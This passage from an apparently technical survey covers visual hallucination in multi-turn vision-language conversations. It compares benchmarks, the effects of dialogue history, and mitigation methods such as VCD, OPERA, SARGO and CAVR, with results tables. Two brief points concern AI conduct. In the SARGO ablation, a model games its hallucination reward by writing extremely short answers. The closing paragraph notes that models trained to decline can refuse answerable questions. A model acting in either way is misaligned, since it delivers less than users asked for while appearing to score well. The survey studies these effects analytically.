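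Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. InternVL2.5 (1 to 26 billion parameters) and LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion) hallucinated about as much at every size, or slightly less at larger sizes. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated more at 72 billion parameters than at 3 billion, with a peak at 32 billion on three of the scores. The larger versions may describe more of the image, and any object missing from the annotations would count as invented even if it were in the image.

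GPT-5.4 mini, the newest commercial model in the study, scored worse than the older GPT-4o on all three sets of images. On COCO photographs, its average graph distance was 80.6, against 60.5 for GPT-4o. This distance also counts omissions, but missing objects can't explain the gap because GPT-5.4 mini covered slightly more objects than GPT-4o on all three sets. Its replies probably contained more that was not in the annotations, but some of that may have been true. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have suited it, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small version of a newer model. The result is therefore weak evidence that newer models hallucinate more.

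### Adapting to a model's weak points

An examiner can also adapt its questions without holding a conversation. In *SEAM* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026), a question writer sees how a model answered and then tries another question about the same image. The model receives each question without the earlier questions and answers. In one example, it correctly said that a tennis player's shoes were black and rejected the claim that they were white, but then accepted a third question's assumption that they were white.

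SEAM covers ten kinds of error, from miscounting to claims about a person's intentions that no image could support. One language model writes the questions, a second checks that they are valid, and a third judges the answers. SEAM also learns from earlier attempts, rewriting its rules for each model before the final test. The table shows the percentage of 1,200 test images for which it produced a valid question that drew a hallucination:

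| Model | One attempt | Two attempts with feedback | Two attempts with feedback and new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.3 | 27.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14.8 | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 10.7 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.8 | 31.2 | 33.4 |

Having a second attempt explains only part of the increase. On a subset of images, two attempts with feedback succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 28.7% of cases, compared with 17.3% for two independent attempts. Feedback also fixed faulty questions, raising the share of valid ones from 79% to 98%. Counting only valid questions, the success rate was still higher with feedback, at about 29% compared with 22%.

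Adaptation also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 had the second-lowest rate after one attempt and the highest at the end. By then, each model was getting questions shaped by its own earlier answers, and SEAM had adopted eight new sets of rules for GPT-5.2 but only five for Kimi-K2.5, so the final order partly reflects how well the question writer had learned to exploit each model.

The rate in an adaptive test also depends on which model writes the questions. In a test of 100 images with one attempt each, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 21% when Qwen3.5-4B wrote the questions, 28% with Qwen3.6-Plus and 43% with Claude Opus 5.5. Adaptive tests are good at finding weaknesses, but a fixed set of questions gives a fairer comparison between models.

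### Scripted conversations

Scripted tests keep the user's messages the same for every model. *MMDU* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 dialogues, each with 2 to 20 images from Wikipedia. The dialogues average 15 turns, and the longest has 27. GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference answers, and people corrected them. GPT-4o then graded each model's replies against those answers. It also scored highest, at 70.2 out of 100, while the best open model scored 42.8.

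GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it was both co-author and judge, although its grades correlated very closely with those of human experts (0.975). The average also includes marks for creativity and richness, so it isn't a measure of hallucination. For example, a vivid reply that describes an invented collar could lose marks for accuracy but make them up for richness.

*ConvBench* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses shorter conversations to find where errors begin. Each of the 577 conversations has one question about what is in the image, one that requires reasoning and one that asks for something creative. ChatGPT judged whether each reply was better than a reference answer. The researchers ran the conversations with the model's own replies in the history, then again with the reference answer in place of the model's first reply.

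Putting the reference answer in the history raised the models' win rate on the reasoning question by an average of 11.2 percentage points. GPT-4V rose from 39.3% to 47.3%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 19.2% to 33.8%. ConvBench concludes that poor perception had limited the models' reasoning. But a good first answer also gives a model facts and wording to copy. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect when a correct description raised accuracy well above the level with the image alone. The gain therefore reflects the later reply's dependence on the earlier text as well as the model's errors in perception.

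Later scripted tests are larger or more closely controlled. *MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has conversations covering 484 tasks and provides a checklist for grading each turn. MM-Snowball scripts both the false premise and the request to look again.

The most controlled comparison is *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They tested 13 models, each on up to 5,000 tasks with video or audio clips, depending on which media the model accepts. In each conversation, the user's messages were fixed and the model's own replies stayed in the history. They also asked each final question on its own, with only the clip it referred to. Median accuracy was 93.7% for the questions asked on their own and 72.3% in the conversation.

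Suppose a user shares a clip of a brown dog and asks what colour it is. After several more clips, the user shares one of a black dog and asks the model to answer the first question for the new clip. In longer conversations like this, median accuracy was 79.5% when the old and new answers were the same but 48.5% when they differed. In other tasks, the user asked a new question about an earlier clip. Median accuracy was 78.9% when the latest clip did little to suggest a different answer, and 19.9% when it did suggest one.

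Qwen3-Omni could repeat the first question 96.8% of the time but applied it correctly to the new clip only 81.8% of the time, so forgetting alone does not explain the errors. Repeating the question in the last message raised its accuracy to 95.2%. The newest Qwen models handled competing clips much better than the older ones. In the hardest condition, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 79.2% and Qwen3-VL only 23.0%, but MiMo-V2.5, also from 2026, scored 15.4%, so not every recent model improved. The size of these effects is specific to the benchmark, because Sun and colleagues designed the tasks to be easy when asked directly and to show a measurable effect of conversation history.

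### Whose replies go into the history

A test designer also has to decide what the history contains. If a script supplies both sides, every model reaches the last question with the same text, and the designer can change one earlier reply and measure the effect. Suresh and colleagues did this in their video test, where the user's clues stayed the same. They replaced the model's own earlier replies with the word "Noted.", with a wrong answer or with the right one. These are the accuracies on the last question:

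| Model | Own replies (%) | "Noted." (%) | Wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B can score very poorly or almost perfectly, depending on the script. GPT-4.1 varies much less, so the models' ranking also depends on the script. Even the neutral reply "Noted." affected models differently, helping GPT-4.1 but cutting Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy by more than half.

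The style of a scripted history can affect a model's ranking even when the facts stay the same. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes a text-only role-play test with two versions of the same earlier replies, one specific and natural, the other generic and repetitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the natural version and below it after the generic one.

Keeping the model's own replies avoids these artificial histories and lets real errors build up. But models then no longer get the same test at later turns. A model that invents a collar early has a harder conversation from then on, so a low score at turn 5 may come from a single mistake at turn 1. With an adaptive examiner, the questions can also differ between models, because each one depends on the previous reply.

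The choice of simulated user can affect a model's score. Wang and Rambow checked this by replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemini-3.1-Flash as the partner that describes the target picture and answers questions. The tested models' average accuracy fell by 1.1 points when they started with a full description and by 3.5 points when they started with a vague one, but their ranking hardly changed. The models also did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with descriptions written by people, so a simulated partner can make a test easier than real use.

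Real users also write differently from simulated ones. In the text conversations studied in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people typically used 34 words to convey each part of what they wanted, 40% fewer than any simulated user. A third of people's messages only repeated something they had already said.

Models can also be tested in conversations with live users. *VisionArena* (2024), which followed the smaller *WildVision* (2024), collects 230,000 real conversations with 38 vision-language models. In 30,000 of them, users compared two anonymous models and voted for the reply they preferred. The conversations show what people actually ask, but each user brings different images and questions, and nobody has annotated the images beforehand. Users can also vote without checking every detail, so a fluent reply can win even if it describes a collar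 that isn't in the image.

Researchers could replay the user's messages from a real conversation to every model and annotate the conversation's images. This would work for messages that don't depend on the model's earlier replies, such as "What colour is the dog?", but not for messages that respond to a particular reply, such as "No, I meant the other one".

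## Methods for keeping replies tied to the image

Developers can try to prevent visual hallucinations by changing how the model chooses its words, what its layers compute, or how it is trained, or by having it check the image again before it answers. Researchers have tested most of these methods on captions and single questions, and only a few in conversations.

### Contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) changes how a model chooses each word. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, found that noise in an image pushes a model towards its language prior. When they added noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model favoured "yellow" and "green". VCD therefore runs the model on both the original image v and a noisy copy v′, and combines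 the two scores for each possible next word w:

adjusted score(w) = (1 + α) × score(w | v) − α × score(w | v′)

The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1.

Suppose a reply about the umbrella photograph so far reads "The dog has a brown", and the only options for the next word are "collar" and "coat". With the original image, "collar" scores 2.0 and "coat" scores 1.5, which gives "collar" a probability of 0.62. With the noisy image, "collar" still scores 2.0, but "coat" drops to 0.5. The adjusted scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 for "collar" and 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "coat", so "coat" now has a probability of 0.62.

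The subtraction can also promote absurd words. If "bicycle" scored −4 with the original image and −11 with the noisy one, its adjusted score would be 3.0, the highest. To prevent this, VCD discards any word whose original probability is less than β times that of the most probable word. With the default β of 0.1, VCD discards "bicycle" because it was only about 0.0025 times as probable as "collar".

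VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points for three models from 2023, compared with ordinary sampling. Later studies attribute much of this kind of gain to other causes. Raising β leaves fewer words to choose from, and at β = 1 only the most probable word remains (greedy decoding). Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that greedy decoding alone accounts for most of the improvement in captions. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size, benchmark scores stayed the same or improved.

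They also checked whether VCD works against false answers in particular, which would mean pushing a model away from "yes" more strongly when the object is absent. It pushed a randomly chosen false "yes" further than a randomly chosen true one only 52.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simple classifier could tell from LLaVA-1.5-7B's vectors at layer 8 whether the object was present, so the information was available inside the model.

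*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) explains how VCD can raise accuracy on POPE simply by making the model say "yes" more often. On one set of questions, half the correct answers were "yes", but greedy decoding gave "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

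### OPERA's penalty

*OPERA* (2023) also changes how the model chooses words, but it uses the model's attention instead of a second image. It links hallucinations to summary tokens, which are text tokens that later words attend to heavily while attending little to the image. During beam search, OPERA lowers the score of any partial reply whose recent words concentrate their attention on one earlier token.

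For example, the continuation "wears a collar" might have a log-probability of −1.0 and "sits on the pavement" −1.2. If the first gets a penalty of 0.5 and the second gets none, their scores become −1.5 and −1.2, so the second now ranks higher. If the attention pattern persists, OPERA goes back to the summary token and tries a different continuation.

Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary decoding on LLaVA-1.5. The last column shows accuracy on MMMU, the set of college-level problems with images:

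| Decoding | Captions with an invented object (%) | Mentioned objects that were invented (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) | Average caption length | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 58.3 | 17.8 | 69.8 | 101.8 | 33.7 |
| Beam search | 56.2 | 16.2 | 76.4 | 102.6 | 33.8 |
| VCD | 51.6 | 15.1 | 70.9 | 103.5 | 26.9 |
| OPERA | 50.5 | 14.5 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 33.7 |

VCD produces fewer invented objects and slightly more real ones than sampling. Its coverage is 5.5 points lower than that of beam search, and its MMMU score is about 7 points lower than that of either method. OPERA keeps nearly all the coverage of beam search. It cut the share of captions with an invented object by about 10%, but this could be because it also made captions about 10% shorter. The drop in the share of mentioned objects that were invented is better evidence for OPERA, although shorter captions may also reduce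 this share by leaving out later words, where errors can be more common.

### Returning visual tokens to later layers

MemVR, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, works inside the network. When the model is very uncertain about the next word, MemVR feeds the visual tokens back in through the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The model can then search these tokens as a memory when processing the current position.

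Suppose the model has written "Around its neck, the dog has" and gives similar probabilities to "a", "nothing" and "brown" as the next word. MemVR would use the current vector to search the visual tokens and ideally retrieve those for the bare fur.

MemVR searches the image a second time only when the model is uncertain. If the model assigns a 99% probability to the collar saying "Max", there is no second search. A second search can also only retrieve what the encoder recorded, so it can't recover details too small or blurred to reach the visual tokens.

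### Training on preferences and rewards

Training can change the model so that it needs no extra steps when it replies. In preference learning, a judge compares two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. RLAIF-V gets these judgements from AI models instead of people. If an image shows a brown dog with no collar, the judge should prefer a reply that mentions only the brown dog to one that adds a collar.

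A judgement on a whole reply gives imprecise feedback. Rejecting "a woman with a red umbrella and a dog with a collar" also makes the woman, the umbrella and the dog less probable, though all three are correct. SARGO, a reinforcement learning method, tries to separate the correct words from the false ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, trained three small open models on 10,000 labelled photographs:

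1. The model writes eight replies about each image.
2. A reward favours replies with few invented objects. It also compares each reply with one from the untrained model, and falls if the new reply covers fewer objects, is much shorter or repeats itself.
3. The reply's advantage A is its reward relative to the average of the eight. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable.
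4. The model scores every word of its reply twice, once normally and once with the image's labels and captions in the prompt. A word that becomes more probable with this extra information is probably correct.

Each word then gets its own share of the update:

word's advantage = A × exp(s × a)

The value a is the log ratio of the word's two probabilities, minus the average log ratio over the reply. The sign s is +1 if the reply is above average both overall and on hallucination, −1 if it is below average on both, and 0 if the two disagree.

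Suppose a reply has A = −1 and s = −1, and consider only the words "dog" and "collar". The labels double the probability of "dog" and halve that of "collar", so a is 0.69 for "dog" and −0.69 for "collar". "Dog" gets −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 and "collar" gets −1 × 2 = −2, so training lowers the probability of the false word, "collar", four times as strongly as that of "dog". In a good reply, the weights are swapped and "dog" gets the larger boost.

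These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. OPA-DPO and SymMPO are preference learning methods. GRPO uses SARGO's reward but treats all the words in a reply alike.

| Training | Mentioned objects that were invented (%) | Replies with a hallucination (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| OPA-DPO | 5.9 | 38.5 | 66.6 |
| SymMPO | 6.0 | 36.5 | 66.9 |
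| GRPO | 7.2 | 46.4 | 71.5 |
| SARGO | 3.9 | 36.7 | 76.2 |
| SARGO without the coverage reward | 4.1 | 35.3 | 62.3 |
| SARGO without the length and repetition check | 1.7 | 6.8 | 58.0 |

The last row has by far the lowest hallucination rates, but only because the model learned to write extremely short answers. The two preference methods also lost more than 7 points of coverage, so part of their improvement may come from replies that mention less. SARGO reduced hallucination without this loss.

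SARGO's reward counts invented objects much as CHAIR does, so some improvement on such scores is to be expected. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4, the share of hallucinated sentences also fell, from 34.5% to 13.7%, which supports the result. All these tests use single replies, so they don't measure how the trained models handle a false statement in the dialogue history.

### Looking at the image again

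ReGround, the method of Peng and colleagues, has the model check its own reasoning. The model answers once and, if it decides a check is needed, writes a short note on what to look for. The system then shows the model the image again, and the model revises its answer. For the umbrella photograph, the note might be "I need to check whether anything is around the dog's neck."

To teach this, Peng and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write notes for the training examples without revealing the answers. They trained smaller models on 68,477 examples, including some that needed no check, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' decisions about when to look again.

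To find out whether the note mattered, they kept the points at which the model looked again fixed and changed only the note. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on HallusionBench:

| Note before the second look | Score |
|---|---|
| No second look | 64.7 |
| "Please look at the image again carefully." | 62.6 |
| Written by the trained model | 71.5 |
| Written by the 72-billion-parameter model | 73.3 |

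The general request did more harm than good because the model abandoned some correct answers. Checking too often caused the same problem. When Peng and colleagues left out the training examples that needed no check, the model looked again in about 85% of cases instead of 32%, and its score after the first stage of training fell from 69.7 to 67.2. The full method also helped another model, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained between 1.1 and 3.4 points on each of eight benchmarks.

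### CAVR, a method for conversations

Jiang and colleagues designed conflict-aware visual rectification (CAVR) for errors that spread through the dialogue history. It needs no training and has two parts.

The first part resembles MemVR. CAVR measures uncertainty as the entropy of the next-word probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that it lies between 0 and 1. If this exceeds a threshold, CAVR mixes visual information into the feed-forward network's output:

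new output = (1 − λ) × FFN(h) + λ × Σ φ(h · vⱼ) vⱼ

Here h is the current vector, FFN(h) is the normal output, and vⱼ are the visual tokens. The function φ turns each dot product into a weight, so the sum works like attention over the image. λ sets how much of this sum to add. The threshold has to be low because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an even choice between "brown" and "black" gives an uncertainty of only about 0.07.

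The second part blends the scores for the next word computed with and without the history:

final scores = (1 − r) × (scores with history) + r × (scores without history)

r = min(k × D, 1)

D measures how much the image changes the model's prediction. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the prediction from the image and current question and the prediction from the question alone. When D is large, CAVR gives the history less weight. The constant k sets how strongly CAVR responds to D.

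Leaving out the conversation history should help if the model has wrongly mentioned a collar and the user then asks, "Is the dog wearing a collar?" The question makes sense on its own, and the earlier false statement can't influence the answer.

Removing the history can make the model answer about the wrong object when the user asks "What colour is it?" after a question about the dog. Suppose that with the full conversation, the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.9 and "red" 0.1. Without the history, it may take "it" to mean the umbrella and give "red" 0.9. If the model gives each colour 0.5 from the question alone, D is about 0.15. Any k above about 3.4 then makes r greater than 0.5, and the answer changes from the correct "brown" to "red". D measures whether the image matters, but not whether the model has found the right object. On the pronoun instructions in JAG-D, Qwen3-VL-8B found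 the right object three times as often with the dialogue as without it.

A system could rewrite a question such as "What colour is it?" as "What colour is the dog?" and then remove the conversation history. This kind of rewriting helped in *MM-Conv*, but it could also preserve an error. If an earlier reply falsely mentioned a collar, the system could rewrite "What is written on it?" as "What is written on the dog's collar?"

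### Tests in conversation

Jiang and colleagues tested CAVR and six other training-free methods on MM-Snowball, their six-turn benchmark with a false premise at turn 3. One of the six was residual visual decoding (RVD), an earlier method from Zhong and colleagues, whose way of blending predictions CAVR follows. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Correct at turns 3–5 |
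|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.30 | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 | 0.15 |
| VCD | 51.20 | 32.70 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 47.00 | 0.10 |
| OPERA | 51.25 | 32.95 | 8.10 | 2.90 | 46.95 | 0.15 |
| MemVR | 51.65 | 32.70 | 8.60 | 3.20 | 47.65 | 0.15 |
| RVD | 51.80 | 32.80 | 8.95 | 3.30 | 47.20 | 0.20 |
| CAVR | 51.65 | 33.05 | 9.15 | 3.50 | 47.85 | 0.30 |

No method changed the results much. The test has 2,000 dialogues, so CAVR's gain at turn 5 is seven more correct answers, and its gain in the last column is three more dialogues. CAVR reduced the relative fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 5 only from 93.9% to 93.2%, although Jiang and colleagues write that it "significantly" flattens the decline. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were similar, with accuracy at turn 5 rising from 0.50% to 0.65%.

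The design of the questions may explain part of this. The question at turn 3 contains the false premise, so removing the history doesn't remove the error. The question at turn 4 refers to the false detail with a pronoun, which the model can't interpret without the history. The inference at turn 5 also starts from the false detail. CAVR might do better on clear questions that follow a false reply, but this benchmark doesn't test those separately.

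The differences between models are far larger than the effect of any method. Without any of these methods, GPT-5 was right 49.4% of the time at turn 5 and Kimi K2.5 was right 65.2% of the time. The comparison doesn't show why these models were more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since they differ from it in size, training and much else. But it suggests that, for this problem, replacing a weak model helps more than adding one of these methods to it.

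*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (CEDI) compared four methods for reducing hallucination in conversation with their base models, using 200 images. It applied OPERA and RLAIF-V to LLaVA-1.5-7B, REVERSE to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Sentinel to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. REVERSE has the model verify what it writes and try again, and Sentinel intervenes early, at the level of single sentences. Only RLAIF-V consistently reduced hallucination, while the others did about as badly as their base models or worse.

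The comparison between RLAIF-V and OPERA is the fairest, because both started from the same model. OPERA also did poorly in the human annotations of CEDI conversations, where LLaVA-1.5 made errors in more of its sentences with OPERA than without it, although OPERA had done well on captions in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. One success on a model from 2023 doesn't show that preference learning works better in general, or that RLAIF-V would help a current model as much.

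### Asking the model to look again

Users can't change how a commercial assistant generates text, but they can ask it to check the image. On MM-Snowball, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no other remedy scored 3.15% at turn 5 and 46.90% at turn 6, when it was asked to do this. By comparison, CAVR raised the turn 5 score by 0.35 points. Part of the rise at turn 6 probably comes from easier questions.

ReGround's experiment seems to contradict this result, since a similar request lowered the score there. The results may differ because the share of wrong answers was different beforehand. For example, a request might make a model spoil 10% of its correct answers and fix 12% of its wrong ones. If 65% of its answers were correct, it would lose 6.5 points and gain 4.2, for a net loss of 2.3. If only 3% were correct, it would lose 0.3 points and gain 11.6. Asking again is therefore most useful when there is reason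 to doubt the reply. ReGround's results also suggest that a specific request, such as "Check whether there is anything around the dog's neck", works better than a general one.

If the system has deleted visual tokens to save memory, the user may need to upload the image again. In Layered-VQA, the models first received the image in pieces, and showing them the whole image at the end also helped.

### Speed, fluency and refusals

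*First Logit Boosting* (2026) points out that contrastive methods need two passes through the model for every word. It also found that they correct each word separately and don't stop the image's influence from fading over a long reply. CAVR needs three predictions per word: one with the full conversation, one without the history and one from the question alone. The last two have less text to process, and a system can run all three in parallel, but the additional predictions still take extra computation.

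ReGround adds some time to every question, but most of the delay comes when the model looks at the image again. On a set of 2,255 questions, the average time per question rose from 0.79 to 1.39 seconds. Questions answered without a second look averaged 0.95 seconds, and those with one averaged 2.31. RLAIF-V and SARGO need more computation during training, but the finished model needs no extra passes.

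Changing word scores can also make the text less natural. *ClearSight* (2025) argues that subtracting the language prior, as VCD does, makes text less coherent, because a model also needs that prior to write well. Zhao and colleagues measured the perplexity of OPERA's replies, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. On MMHal-Bench, it was 45.2 for OPERA and 10.5 for beam search. On HallusionBench, OPERA's perplexity was higher than beam search's with one of the two language models they used and lower with the other. Perplexity is only a rough guide to how people would judge the writing.

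Needless refusals are harder to assess, because neither *CEDI* nor MM-Snowball reports them separately for these methods. CHAIR can't detect them either, since a reply such as "I can't tell" mentions no objects and so invents none. But the model that *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes also began to decline questions it could have answered, so the risk is real. A fair test would ask "What is written on the dog's collar?" about images with a readable tag and images without one, and count the refusals for each.
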